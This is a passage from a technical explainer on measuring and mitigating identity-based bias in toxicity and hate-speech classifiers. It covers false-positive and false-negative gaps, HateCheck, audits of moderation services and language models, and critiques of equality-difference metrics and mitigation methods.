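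A high base rate does not itself cause a high FPR. The FPR is calculated from harmless texts alone, so deleting half of the toxic comments about gay people would change the base rate and the precision but leave the FPR at 11.9%. If a classifier scores harmless comments about every group alike, the FPRs are equal whatever the base rates are. The identity only determines which combinations of numbers are possible, so an evaluator has to look at the texts to find out why a classifier has a particular combination.

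The identity does not make the gap acceptable either. Someone who writes a harmless comment about gay people is still 4.6 times as likely to have it flagged, and equal precision does not help that person. A better classifier would also shrink the gap. With a precision of 0.95 and an FNR of 0.05, the FPRs would be 0.4% and 2.0%. The gap would fall from 9.3 percentage points to about 1.5, though the ratio would still be 4.6.

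*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows how the pattern can arise even with a well-calibrated score. Its example has two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At a common threshold of 0.50, precision is similar in the two groups (73.1% and 68.5%), but the FPRs are 26.7% and 9.3%, and the FNRs 28.2% and 52.6%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 puts all four error rates between 26% and 29%. Chouldechova's identity implies that the second group's precision then drops to about 54%.

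The FPR also depends on which harmless texts are in the data. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* gives the example of defendants who will not reoffend and whom no court would detain. If more of them enter the data, the FPR falls, although the court detains the same people as before. Likewise, if users posted another 716 plainly harmless comments about gay people and the classifier flagged none of them, the FPR in the table would halve to 5.9%, although the site would still remove the same 85 comments.

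### Comparing texts of similar difficulty

One way to address these problems is to compare error rates only among texts that are alike in some relevant way. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) did this in *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* for a Google classifier that detects content that violates a product policy. They compared groups of users, a few of whom had shared their demographics, so the groups were defined by who wrote a text rather than whom it mentions.

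Several raters scored each item, and an item counted as harmless if its average score was below a threshold. The harmless items from one group, which the paper calls Group 1, were more often just below the threshold, where the raters themselves were unsure. The classifier made more mistakes on such items whoever had posted them. Beutel and colleagues therefore compared FPRs within each range of ratings and then averaged the differences:

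conditional gap = Σₐ pₐ × (FPR of the group in range a − FPR of everyone else in range a)

The weights pₐ add up to 1. Equal weights are a reasonable default, but an evaluator can also weight each range by how common it is in the group's own texts, which better reflects its members' experience.

In this invented example, the classifier treats the two sets of harmless comments identically within each row:

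| Harmless comments | Share, group | Share, others | FPR, group | FPR, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agree | 50% | 95% | 2% | 2% |
| Raters disagree | 50% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| **All** | | | **11%** | **2.9%** |

The ordinary gap is 8.1 percentage points and the conditional gap is zero, so the whole difference comes from the group's larger share of disputed comments.

In the real system, a gap remained. Group 1's FPR was 5.3 times everyone else's in the first measurement, and the ratio was 2.62 for the original type of model in the later results. The smaller figure apparently takes ratings into account, though Beutel and colleagues don't say so outright. If so, the mix of items explained a good part of the original gap but far from all of it.

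The result depends on what the evaluator holds constant. If the evaluator compares groups within each use of a product, for example, a high error rate for a use that one group prefers would not show up as a gap between groups. Ratings are a more defensible choice, but they can be biased. If raters hesitate over a harmless comment *because* it mentions gay people, the comment moves into the "disagree" row, and the comparison hides the same bias in the classifier. Beutel and colleagues assume that their raters are unbiased and call for research on whether this is true.

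A conditional gap of zero also doesn't reduce the errors users face. In the example, the site still flags 11% of the group's harmless comments. The ordinary gap better measures that burden, while the conditional gap is better evidence of whether the classifier treats similar texts differently.

### HateCheck and identical sentences

The strictest version of this approach compares sentences that are identical except for the identity term, which *HateCheck* makes possible for hate speech. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote its 3,728 short English test cases to cover 29 kinds of text, which they chose after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen kinds are hateful, including threats and deliberately misspelled abuse. The other 11 are harmless texts that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" or a quotation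 of hate speech by someone condemning it. Most cases come from templates with a blank for one of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

Results for each kind of text are much more informative than one overall FPR. Perspective correctly passed 84% of neutral statements that name a group, but only 16% of texts that quote hate speech to denounce it and 28% of reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves. SiftNinja, another commercial service, passed every neutral statement but caught only 8% of explicit expressions of hatred, such as "I hate" followed by a group's name.

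Reclaimed slurs exist for only some of the seven groups, so the groups' harmless cases differ. A classifier that flags every slur will have a higher FPR for the groups with reclaimed slurs, even if it ignores ordinary identity terms. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, omits reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalents.

#### Wang and Song's method

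Wang and Song used HateCheck to separate the effect of the identity term from the effect of the mix of cases. Of the 553 templates that name a group, 421 have a version for all seven groups with the same label. The other 132 exist for only some groups, and 81 of those test reclaimed slurs. On the shared templates, Wang and Song calculated each group's excess error:

Δ_g = (1/|T|) Σₜ [eₜ,g − (1/6) Σₕ≠g eₜ,ₕ]

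eₜ,g is 1 if the model misclassifies template t with group g and 0 if it doesn't. T is the set of 325 hateful templates for excess misses and the set of 96 harmless templates for excess false positives. This is a conditional comparison in which every template is its own category and has equal weight.

If a model misses a template only in the version about women, that template contributes 1 to the excess for women and −1/6 to the excess for each of the other six groups. The seven excesses always add up to zero, so a large gap for one group makes the others look slightly better.

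In September 2026, they asked four language models for a verdict, a confidence score and a brief reason for every case. Excess misses are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | Hateful templates where the verdict varied by group | Excess misses, women | Excess misses, immigrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 10.5% | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | 2.9 (1.0 to 5.1) |
| DeepSeek Flash | 6.2% | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | 0.8 (−0.6 to 2.3) |
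| GLM-5.3-Flash | 2.2% | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | −0.2 (−1.0 to 0.7) |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.9% | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | −0.2 (−0.4 to 0.0) |

Hy4 Preview missed 30 of the 325 hateful statements about women, or 9.2%, compared with an average of about 0.9% for the other six groups. Röttger and colleagues had already found that two older classifiers made more errors on texts about women than on those about some other groups.

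#### Missed hatred of women

When Hy4 Preview, DeepSeek Flash or GLM-5.3-Flash missed a hostile statement about women, 56% to 73% of the explanations called it a personal matter or denied that it targeted a group. When the same model correctly flagged the same sentence about another group, at most 7% did.

When the prompt included HateCheck's definition of hate speech, Hy4 Preview's excess for women fell only to 6.7 points, and the interval for the change included zero. The model also missed 13 statements about immigrants that it had previously caught, on the grounds that immigrants were not on the definition's list.

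Some of the gap for women may reflect a dispute over the labels. DeepSeek Flash did not classify "I really am just going to murder that woman" as hate speech, but it did when the sentence named any of the other six groups. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to one person, while "that trans person" draws attention to the group, so swapping the terms arguably changes the meaning. This can't explain all of the misses, because Hy4 Preview missed "Women are just so sickening", which is plainly about women in general.

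#### False positives and reclaimed slurs

Most false-positive gaps shrank when the groups appeared in the same sentences. On all of HateCheck's harmless cases, GLM-5.3-Flash had an FPR of 10.4% for texts about Black people and at most 3.6% for any other group. On the shared templates, the excess for Black people was 3.6 points. Eight of the model's 13 false positives for Black people were texts that used reclaimed slurs, which the shared templates exclude.

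The remaining excess comes from very few sentences. With 96 harmless templates, one error changes a group's FPR by about one percentage point. If the other five false positives all came from shared templates, the FPR for Black people on those templates was 5.2%, and one or two fewer errors would have removed much of the excess.

Testing sentences that differ only in the identity term shows whether that term affects the verdict, but it misses a real harm. A site that deletes reclaimed slurs silences Black and gay users in a way it doesn't silence others. No shared template can measure this, because the other groups have no equivalent sentence. Wang and Song acknowledge that flagging such language penalizes the norms of the group that uses it.

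MiniMax M3.1 Flash also wrongly flagged 27 of 173 texts that quote hate speech to condemn it, but these errors were spread evenly across the groups.

### Mistaken and disputed labels

All of these comparisons assume that the labels are correct. On 26 HateCheck cases, the predictions of all four of Wang and Song's models differed from the label, nearly ten times as many cases as would be expected if the models' errors were independent. In 24 of the 26, the text abuses an individual or an unprotected target, as in "You are human garbage". HateCheck labels these texts non-hateful because they don't attack a protected group. The models' predictions evidently reflect a broader definition of hate speech, so counting these disagreements as false positives measures a difference in definitions.

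Röttger and colleagues avoided much of this trouble by leaving out kinds of text whose label is contested, such as jokes. Five annotators then judged each case, and at least four agreed with the intended label on 99.4% of the original cases. Ordinary comments are not filtered this way. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) cites a check of 1,000 texts from a Google dataset about emotions, which found that 30% were mislabeled. It argues that errors in test labels make a fairness audit unreliable.

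Errors in the audit's labels can create a gap even if raters are equally careless about every group. Suppose a classifier is perfect and raters overlook one toxic comment in ten. If 80 of every 1,000 comments about one group are toxic, the classifier correctly flags eight that the raters called harmless, so its measured FPR is 8/928, or 0.9%. If 284 of every 1,000 comments about another group are toxic, the measured FPR is 28/744, or 3.8%. The gap of nearly three points comes entirely from the raters' mistakes and the difference in base rates.

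Rater bias can also hide a gap, because the more closely a classifier reproduces its raters' bias, the fairer it looks by their labels. The classifier in the first table wrongly flagged 85 of 716 harmless comments about gay people. If raters had the same bias and labelled 50 of those 85 toxic, the measured FPR would fall from 11.9% to 35/666, or 5.3%.

Wang, Liu and Levy (2020) proved in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* that when raters' error rates differ by group, training a classifier on their labels to meet a parity requirement can make it less accurate and less fair.

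Some studies have no labels. Ghimire calculated FPRs for the two dialects by treating all 20,000 tweets as harmless. Reichert and colleagues made the same assumption about 1,984 tweets by members of the US House of Representatives. Such tests measure the share of texts a classifier flags, which equals the FPR only if every text is harmless.

Hartmann and colleagues audited five moderation services, and two of the researchers reviewed 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives. Depending on the service, they judged 2% to 13% of the false positives to be hateful after all, and 7% to 12% of the false negatives to be harmless. They were unsure about a further 9% to 18%, either because the label was unclear or because they couldn't tell what had caused the error.

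### Audits of moderation services

Hartmann and colleagues' audit also shows how much error rates depend on the kind of text. They ran each service on four datasets, balancing hateful and harmless texts overall and within each group. The table gives FPRs, with FNRs in brackets.

| Service | ToxiGen (indirect, mostly machine-written) | Forum comments | HateXplain (short posts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% (51.9%) | 7.5% (8.1%) | 44.2% (20%) |
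| Google | 39.1% (35.5%) | 58.4% (1.8%) | 76.8% (4%) |
| Microsoft | 16.4% (63.9%) | 20.4% (28.1%) | 61.2% (10.3%) |
| OpenAI | 5.6% (33.2%) | 17.1% (25.6%) | 41.1% (8.9%) |
| Perspective | 1.2% (75.4%) | 3.3% (20.9%) | 42.3% (20.6%) |

OpenAI's FPR was seven times as high on HateXplain as on ToxiGen. If most texts about one group resembled HateXplain and most texts about another resembled ToxiGen, the service would show a large gap between the groups even if it ignored identity terms. Balancing the classes removes the conflict between precision and error rates, but it doesn't make the groups' harmless texts equally hard to classify. Hartmann and colleagues warn that a group with more borderline cases will have higher error rates, so they swapped identity terms within sentences.

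The two approaches sometimes disagreed. Google's service had extreme FPRs for some groups. On ToxiGen, it flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of those 200. Based on its error rates, the researchers also expected terms for Muslims to raise its scores sharply, but swapping the terms showed no such effect. They suggest that related words such as "Islam" may explain the mismatch and call for further research.

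Elsewhere, the two approaches agreed. All five services gave higher scores to texts with terms for LGBTQ+ people than to the same texts with terms for a dominant group. Terms for Latino people tended to lower scores in most tests, and the services, especially Microsoft's, were more likely to miss hateful texts about Latino and Asian people.

In the review of false positives, neutral sentences in which only the identity term had raised the score made up 6% of Perspective's errors and 15% to 27% of the other services'. Many of the rest contained slurs, described a group without attacking it, or argued against hate speech. A site could therefore fix its classifier's response to bare identity terms and still remove many harmless comments about the same groups.

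#### Different systems, same sentences

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) avoided differences in text between groups by building 1.3 million sentences from the same phrases for 125 groups. They ran the sentences through seven systems, including Perspective, moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and general models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced.

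The systems scored the same sentences very differently. Mistral's moderation service gave hateful sentences about Christians an average score of 0.97, while Perspective gave them 0.59. For 98 of the 125 groups, the systems' average scores had a standard deviation above 0.2. The scores are not on a common scale, so these differences alone don't show which system protects a group better.

Scores also varied by group within the same set of phrases. Averaged over the systems, hateful sentences scored 0.82 when they targeted a sexual orientation and 0.50 when they targeted an interest group such as animal rights activists. Some of that difference is probably correct, because HateCheck's definition of hate speech excludes abuse of activists. The low scores are errors only under a broader definition.

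The same difficulty affects the false positives. Most systems gave positive sentences without slurs an average score below 0.02, while Perspective and Mistral's service averaged about 0.1. But the positive sentences included praise for white nationalists, which Mistral's service scored above 0.99 and OpenAI's scored at 0.02. Mistral's score is a false positive only if praising white nationalists is harmless. Scores also differed for sentences that call people "great" but refer to them with a racial slur. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored such sentences about Black people between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's service scored them between 0.02 and 0.14.

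Fasching and Lelkes also compared each system's scores with its yes-or-no verdicts. The two dedicated services appeared to use a fixed threshold for every group, about 0.40 for OpenAI and 0.63 for Mistral, while the general models' thresholds appeared to vary by group. Mistral Large, for instance, tended to label sentences about Christians hateful at scores of about 0.4 or higher, but sentences about Asian people only at about 0.5 or higher. Such a model can give two sentences the same score but different verdicts, so an AUC calculated from the scores can miss a gap in the verdicts. If a site acts on the verdicts, an evaluator needs to calculate FPRs and FNRs from them.

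## Comparing mitigation methods by equality differences

A classifier that flags everything or nothing has an FPED and an FNED of zero. Apart from sampling error, so does one that ignores the text and flags a random 30% of sentences. Zhang and colleagues stress that the two metrics do not evaluate accuracy, so a mitigation method can lower them by making a classifier worse.

Partial damage works the same way. Suppose a developer replaces a share λ of a classifier's decisions with random ones that flag a share r of the texts. Each term's FPR becomes

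(1 − λ) × FPRₜ + λr,

so every gap from the overall rate shrinks by the factor 1 − λ, and FPED and FNED shrink with it. Classifier A, the invented example that over-flags "gay", had an FPED of 0.50 and an FNED of 0.36. Replacing half of its decisions with coin flips would give 0.25 and 0.18. Meanwhile, its overall FPR would rise from 15% to 32.5% and its FNR from 22% to 36%. A method that halves both sums at a similar cost in accuracy has done no better than the coin.

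A classifier with poor accuracy can also have large gaps. One that flags every sentence about women and none about men has an AUC of 0.5, and its false positive and false negative equality differences are both 1, the maximum for two groups.

### Three methods for reducing gender bias

In *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Park, Shin and Fung (2018) compared mitigation methods on classifiers that detect sexist tweets. The training data were about 18,000 tweets, a third of them sexist, which the dataset's creators had found by searching for words such as "feminazi". Classifiers trained on such data tend to label "You are a good woman" as sexist.

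To measure the bias, the researchers inserted pairs of gender terms, such as "man" and "woman", into Dixon and colleagues' templates. This gave 1,152 sentences (576 pairs), balanced between offensive and inoffensive wording. With only two groups, FPED is the gap between the FPRs for female and male terms.

They tested three methods, alone and in combination:

- Debiased embeddings. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which developers often take from a model trained on a large body of text. The debiased version removes gender stereotypes from these numbers.
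- Gender swapping. The developer adds copies of the training tweets with male words changed to female ones and vice versa, so that neither gender goes with the "sexist" label more often.
- Fine-tuning from a larger corpus. The network first learns from 60,000 tweets labelled for abuse in general, which had produced little gender bias, and then continues training on the sexist tweets.

The table shows some of the results for a convolutional network (CNN), a gated recurrent unit (GRU) and a GRU with attention. A GRU reads a sentence word by word, and attention lets it also learn how much weight to give each word. Each figure is an average of ten training runs.

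| Model and methods | AUC, original test | AUC, templated test | FNED | FPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, no mitigation | 0.906 | 0.635 | 0.305 | 0.263 |
| GRU, no mitigation | 0.887 | 0.633 | 0.301 | 0.254 |
| GRU, swapping | 0.879 | 0.657 | 0.044 | 0.040 |
| GRU, debiased embeddings and swapping | 0.873 | 0.667 | 0.006 | 0.027 |
| GRU, all three | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.081 | 0.059 |
| Attention GRU, no mitigation | 0.890 | 0.631 | 0.315 | 0.306 |
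| Attention GRU, all three | 0.855 | 0.912 | 0.055 | 0.030 |

Park and colleagues call the GRU with debiased embeddings and swapping the most effective combination. It cut FNED by 98% and FPED by 89%, while AUC on the original test fell only from 0.887 to 0.873. But AUC on the templated sentences rose only from 0.633 to 0.667, meaning the model still scored a harmless sentence above a toxic one in a third of all pairs, compared with about one in eleven for the attention GRU with all three methods.

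We can roughly estimate each gender's false positive rate by assuming that scores are normally distributed and that the threshold makes the false positive and false negative rates equal on the templated sentences. An AUC of 0.667 then corresponds to error rates of about 38%, and an AUC of 0.912 to about 17%. Each gender's false positive rate differs from the overall rate by half the FPED, so the GRU would wrongly flag about 39% of harmless sentences about women and 37% of those about men, while the attention GRU would wrongly flag about 18% and 15%. The attention GRU has a slightly larger gap but would make fewer than half as many false positives for either gender.

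The best model therefore depends on the criterion. The GRU with two methods is best by equality differences, the attention GRU with all three is best by templated AUC, and the CNN with no mitigation is best by original AUC. The GRU with swapping alone has almost the same total gap as the attention GRU with all three methods (0.084 and 0.085), although their templated AUCs are 0.657 and 0.912. Adding fine-tuning to the plain GRU roughly doubled its FPED but raised its templated AUC from 0.667 to 0.854, so a developer who looked only at the gaps would have dropped the step that helped most.

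Templated AUC is also flawed here because the toxic templates use words such as "disgusting" and "stupid", which are abusive but not especially sexist. A good detector of sexism might reasonably not flag "You are a stupid man". Networks trained only on the general abuse data, with pre-trained embeddings and no mitigation, had templated AUCs of at least 0.995 and gaps of at most 0.037, so some of the improvement from fine-tuning probably came from learning the kind of abuse that the templates contain. The attention GRU's drop from 0.890 to 0.855 on the original test also suggests this, though that test has the same skew as the training tweets, so a model can score higher on it by using the gender shortcut.

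### Instance weighting

Swapping is practical for two genders but awkward for 50 identity terms, and it can produce nonsense such as "He gives birth". Zhang and colleagues' alternative changes how much each training example counts. They imagine a world without prejudice, in which a comment's label does not depend on the identity term it contains, and treat the real dataset as a biased selection from that world. To undo the selection, they give each comment the weight

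w = Q(y) / P(y | z),

where Q(y) is the overall share of comments with label y, and P(y | z) is the share with that label among comments with the same identity information z.

In the Wikipedia data, 57.4% of comments containing "gay" are toxic, compared with 9.6% of all comments. A harmless comment containing "gay" would therefore get a weight of 0.904/0.426, or about 2.1, and a toxic one would get 0.096/0.574, or about 0.17. After weighting, 9.6% of comments containing "gay" are toxic. In practice, the researchers also included comment length in z and estimated P(y | z) with a separate classifier.

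The correction assumes that selection was biased only by label and identity. If comments about gay people really do attract more abuse, the weighted data won't match the comments the classifier will be used on, so it will probably lose some AUC on ordinary comments.

Zhang and colleagues compared weighting with swapping on the sexist tweets, of which they could still retrieve 12,097:

| Method | AUC, original test | AUC, templated test | FPED | FNED |
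|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.920 | 0.673 | 0.147 | 0.204 |
| Swapping | 0.911 | 0.651 | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| Weighting | 0.897 | 0.686 | 0.057 | 0.086 |
| Debiased embeddings only | 0.900 | 0.624 | 0.049 | 0.099 |
| Debiased embeddings and swapping | 0.890 | 0.611 | 0.008 | 0.013 |
| Debiased embeddings and weighting | 0.881 | 0.647 | 0.007 | 0.024 |

With ordinary embeddings, swapping reduces both gaps more than weighting does, but its templated AUC is lower than with no mitigation. That drop was not statistically significant, but weighting's AUC advantage over swapping was. The combination with the smallest total gap also has the lowest templated AUC in the table, 0.611.

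Debiased embeddings alone cut FPED by two thirds in Zhang and colleagues' study but raised it in all three of Park and colleagues' networks. Zhang and colleagues used a different network, different embeddings and fewer tweets, so a method's effect in one study is weak evidence of its effect in another.

### Levelling down

A gap can close because the worse-served group does better or because the better-served group does worse. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call the second levelling down and object to it when the loss to one group brings no benefit to the other.

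Their example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. A hospital can reclassify Black patients whose risk is uncertain as high risk, which catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. If a gap remains when further false alarms become unacceptable, the hospital can still close it by reclassifying some white patients as low risk. The system then misses more cancers in white patients without catching any more in Black patients.

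Levelling down is a predictable result of how developers choose models. Error rates can be equal at any level, so developers usually look for the most accurate classifier among those whose rates are close enough. Changing the decisions the classifier is least sure of reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have such cases. The way to equalize the rates with the least loss of accuracy is therefore to improve one group's rate and worsen the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran example code from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on income and credit data. They also cite a study of image classifiers in which most fairness methods lowered the average share of positives caught in every group.

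FPED can rank a method first even if it lowers none of the false positive rates (FPRs). Classifier A's FPRs were 40% for "gay" and 5%, 5% and 10% for the other three terms. If one method halves the rate for "gay" and leaves the others alone, FPED falls from 0.50 to 0.20. If another leaves "gay" at 40% and raises the other three to 30%, FPED falls to 0.15, which is the better score.

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept equality metrics as a warning that a system may be harming some groups. They object to using the metrics to select a model. They also object to reports that replace each group's rate with a single measure of inequality, because readers then cannot tell whether a gap closed because one group's rate improved or because another's got worse. They propose setting a minimum acceptable rate for every group instead. In content moderation, this could be a maximum FPR and a maximum FNR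 for every identity term.

### One gap at the expense of the other

With debiased embeddings, the FNED of Park and colleagues' attention GRU improved from 0.315 to 0.291, but its FPED worsened from 0.306 to 0.330. The sum of the two stayed at 0.621, so the method appears to help, hurt or do nothing depending on whether one reports FNED, FPED or the sum. Chance could explain changes this small, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

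Many methods target false positives. Zhang and colleagues cut FPED by 94% by adding balancing examples to the forum comments, but FNED fell by only 6%, from 3.317 to 3.111, which was not statistically significant. Describing this as a 94% reduction in bias would be misleading.

Google's MinDiff has a similar focus. *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework* (Prost and Beutel, 2020) describes how it adds a penalty during training whenever the scores of harmless examples depend on the group. The first version mainly matched the average and spread of scores across groups, and a later one compares whole distributions. The penalty does not cover toxic examples, so an evaluator has to check FNRs separately. Prost and Beutel warn that any loss of accuracy could let more toxic comments through.

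### The same words in mitigation and testing

Most mitigation methods need a list of identity terms, and researchers often test the methods on the same list. Zhang and colleagues used Dixon and colleagues' word list both to weight the Wikipedia comments and to build the test sentences. A low FPED then shows that the method worked for the listed words, but not that it would work for unlisted ones.

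*Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, by Attanasio and colleagues, calls the resulting advantage somewhat unfair and measures how much of it can be lost when the list changes. The paper tests SOC, a method that discourages a classifier from relying on any of 24 listed terms. On templated sentences about women, SOC raised the average subgroup AUC of the language model BERT from 0.710 to 0.781. When the researchers removed "woman" and "women", the only listed terms that also appeared in the test, the AUC fell to 0.686, lower than with no mitigation. SOC's results varied a lot between training runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

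Their own method needs no list. BERT builds its representation of each word from a weighted mix of all the words in the sentence. If aᵢⱼ is the weight that word i gives to word j, the entropy of word i's weights is

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ log aᵢⱼ.

A word's entropy is zero if it draws only on itself, and it reaches the maximum for six words, log 6 (about 1.79), if it draws equally on all six. The method rewards high average entropy during training, which encourages BERT to use context for every word, whether or not the word names a group. Its subgroup AUC was 0.801, higher than SOC's, but SOC with its full list had a slightly higher BPSN AUC (0.766 compared with 0.752).

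To compare list-based methods fairly, an evaluator can hold some identity terms back for testing. Even then, a classifier can ignore identity terms altogether without scoring worse on templates, because each template keeps the same label whichever term fills it. Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner (2021) point out in *SS-BERT* that most methods teach a classifier to pay less attention to these terms, although they can be important evidence of abuse.

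### Mismatched thresholds and numbers of terms

The paper by Attanasio and colleagues also contains a real case of a nearly useless classifier that the equality differences would call perfect. They applied Zhang and colleagues' weighting to a set of English tweets, 88% of them hateful, and tested the model on Dixon and colleagues' 77,000 templated sentences. They report F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of hateful texts caught:

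F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Half of the templated sentences are hateful. A classifier that flags every sentence has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.667 for the hateful class and zero for the harmless class, with an average of 0.333. The published hateful-class and average F1 scores are 0.6666 and 0.3333, so the model must have flagged essentially every sentence, which implies an FPED and an FNED of about zero.

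Its scores were still informative. The average subgroup AUC was 0.741, compared with 0.694 for BERT without mitigation and 0.743 for the entropy method. The problem was mostly the threshold, and one suited to the model would have produced useful decisions and measurable gaps. Dixon and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each model its own threshold.

Comparing totals over different numbers of terms can also mislead. Without mitigation, Zhang and colleagues' sexism model had an FPED of 0.147 over two genders, and their forum model had 3.088 over 50 terms. The forum model's total is 21 times as large, but its average gap is slightly smaller, at 6.2 percentage points per term compared with 7.4 per gender.

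### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the two sums outside toxicity detection. *C2PO*, by Feng and colleagues, adds FPED and FNED together to compare ways of training the language model Llama 2 to avoid stereotyped answers. On the BBQ questions, a common method called DPO had a combined gap of 5.6 and an accuracy of 50.4%, while a related method, CPO, had a gap of 5.8 and an accuracy of 86.8%. On a second test, the model with the smallest gap among the six existing methods (7.1) answered only 26.4% of questions correctly. The paper acknowledges that DPO reduces bias on BBQ only by greatly reducing accuracy. Its own method had the smallest gap and the highest accuracy on both tests, but the ranking of the other methods depends on whether they are compared by gap or by accuracy.

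In *Where Detectors Fail*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat news topics as the groups for fake-news detectors and report accuracy as well as the gaps. In their original dataset, the largest topic had 11 times as many items as the smallest. When they switched to a more balanced dataset, their method's total gap fell by 37.7%. They take this as evidence that imbalance causes the bias. Some of the fall may come from smaller sampling error, since the science topic in the original dataset had only 143 real and 93 fake items for training and testing combined.

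*When to Invoke* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in separating fairness from accuracy. Its method prompts a language model to score versions of a hateful sentence that differ only in the group named. If the scores vary too much, a second prompt asks for scores that are as equal as possible, with a spread of at most 0.02. The study measures success by the variance of the scores across groups. It does not report accuracy or AUC, and all its test sentences are hateful, so it cannot measure false positives.

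The prompt also includes an instruction to add offsets of −0.01, 0 and +0.01 in turn, to avoid identical values. The variance of those three offsets is 0.000067. After mitigation, most of the variances lie between 0.000064 and 0.000075, down from as much as 0.12, so the model evidently followed the instruction. Giving every sentence a score of 0.5 would have produced much the same variance.

One of the paper's illustrations also shows levelling down. Mitigation changes the score from 0.88 to 0.72 for a sentence about Black people, from 0.69 to 0.71 for the version about white people, and from 0.82 to 0.73 for the version about immigrants. A site with a threshold of 0.75 would have caught two of the three hateful sentences before mitigation and would miss all three afterwards. Its FNED on these sentences would then be zero.

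The study by Wang and Song reports results better, giving overall accuracy alongside the signed gaps and their intervals so that readers can decide whether extra accuracy is worth a larger gap. MiniMax M3.1 Flash had the smallest excess of missed hatred against women but also the lowest balanced accuracy (0.953), while DeepSeek Flash had the second-largest excess and the highest balanced accuracy (0.966).

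### Curves and selection rules

Most mitigation methods have a setting that controls their strength. With instance weighting, for example, a developer could raise every weight to a power k, where k = 0 means no mitigation and k = 1 the full correction. Each setting gives a different combination of accuracy and fairness, so when a comparison uses only one model per method, the results depend partly on the settings chosen.

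Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, recommend plotting a curve for each method that shows the best fairness it achieves at each level of performance. If one method's curve lies above another's throughout, that method is better however the reader weighs fairness against performance. The curves often cross, and then the better method depends on how much performance a user will give up for fairness.

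The rule researchers use to select a model can determine which mitigation method looks best. Han and colleagues tested four methods on a task that predicts a person's profession from a short biography. One method repeatedly removes group information from the model's representation of the text. The other three are versions of adversarial training, which trains a second network to predict the group and trains the classifier to prevent it from doing so. The researchers selected a model from each method under seven rules, including highest accuracy, greatest fairness, and greatest fairness within ten percentage points of the original accuracy. They then compared the selected models by their distance from an ideal point with perfect performance and perfect fairness, and each method came closest under at least one rule.

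When this distance is applied to Park and colleagues' results, the choice of test set also affects which model scores better. Here performance is AUC, and unfairness is the average of FPED and FNED. With templated AUC, the distance is 0.33 for the GRU with two methods and 0.10 for the attention GRU with all three, so the attention GRU is much better. With original AUC, the distances are 0.13 and 0.15, so the GRU is better.

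Han and colleagues propose measuring the area under each method's curve, if necessary only over the range of performance and fairness that a user would accept, so that evaluators don't have to select a model. This is a fairer summary of a method, but it is still a single number that doesn't show the results for individual groups. It also weights performance and fairness equally unless the evaluator chooses otherwise. Their checklist for reports is more widely useful. It includes the number of texts for each combination of group and label, the error rate used, whether the comparison uses raw rates, differences or ratios, and how and why the researchers combined the results across groups and classes.

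### A worked comparison

Suppose a forum wants to choose between two mitigation methods, X and Y. Both used a list that included "gay", "Muslim", "woman" and "Canadian". The evaluator also tests "lesbian" and "Sikh", which were on neither method's list. Every term appears in all 300 harmless and 300 toxic templates. Each model uses its equal error rate threshold on ordinary comments.

The first table gives false-positive rates. Each gap is the difference, in percentage points, between a term's rate and the average rate for the four listed terms. The 95% intervals for the gaps come from resampling whole templates.

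| Identity term | FPR, no mitigation | FPR, X | FPR, Y | Gap, X | Gap, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 40% | 26% | 14% | +1 (−2 to 4) | +6 (3 to 9) |
| Muslim | 20% | 25% | 9% | 0 (−3 to 3) | +1 (−1 to 3) |
| woman | 10% | 24% | 6% | −1 (−4 to 2) | −2 (−4 to 0) |
| Canadian | 6% | 25% | 3% | 0 (−3 to 3) | −5 (−7 to −3) |
| **Listed terms** | **19%** | **25%** | **8%** | | |
| lesbian (held out) | 36% | 38% | 22% | +13 (9 to 17) | +14 (10 to 18) |
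| Sikh (held out) | 16% | 27% | 10% | +2 (−1 to 5) | +2 (0 to 4) |

The second table gives false-negative rates in the same form.

| Identity term | FNR, no mitigation | FNR, X | FNR, Y | Gap, X | Gap, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 6% | 29% | 10% | −1 (−4 to 2) | −3 (−5 to −1) |
| Muslim | 12% | 30% | 12% | 0 (−3 to 3) | −1 (−3 to 1) |
| woman | 18% | 31% | 15% | +1 (−2 to 4) | +2 (0 to 4) |
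| Canadian | 20% | 30% | 15% | 0 (−3 to 3) | +2 (0 to 4) |
| **Listed terms** | **14%** | **30%** | **13%** | | |
| lesbian (held out) | 7% | 26% | 9% | −4 (−7 to −1) | −4 (−6 to −2) |
| Sikh (held out) | 13% | 30% | 13% | 0 (−3 to 3) | 0 (−2 to 2) |

The summary measures come last:

| Measure | No mitigation | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPED, listed terms | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
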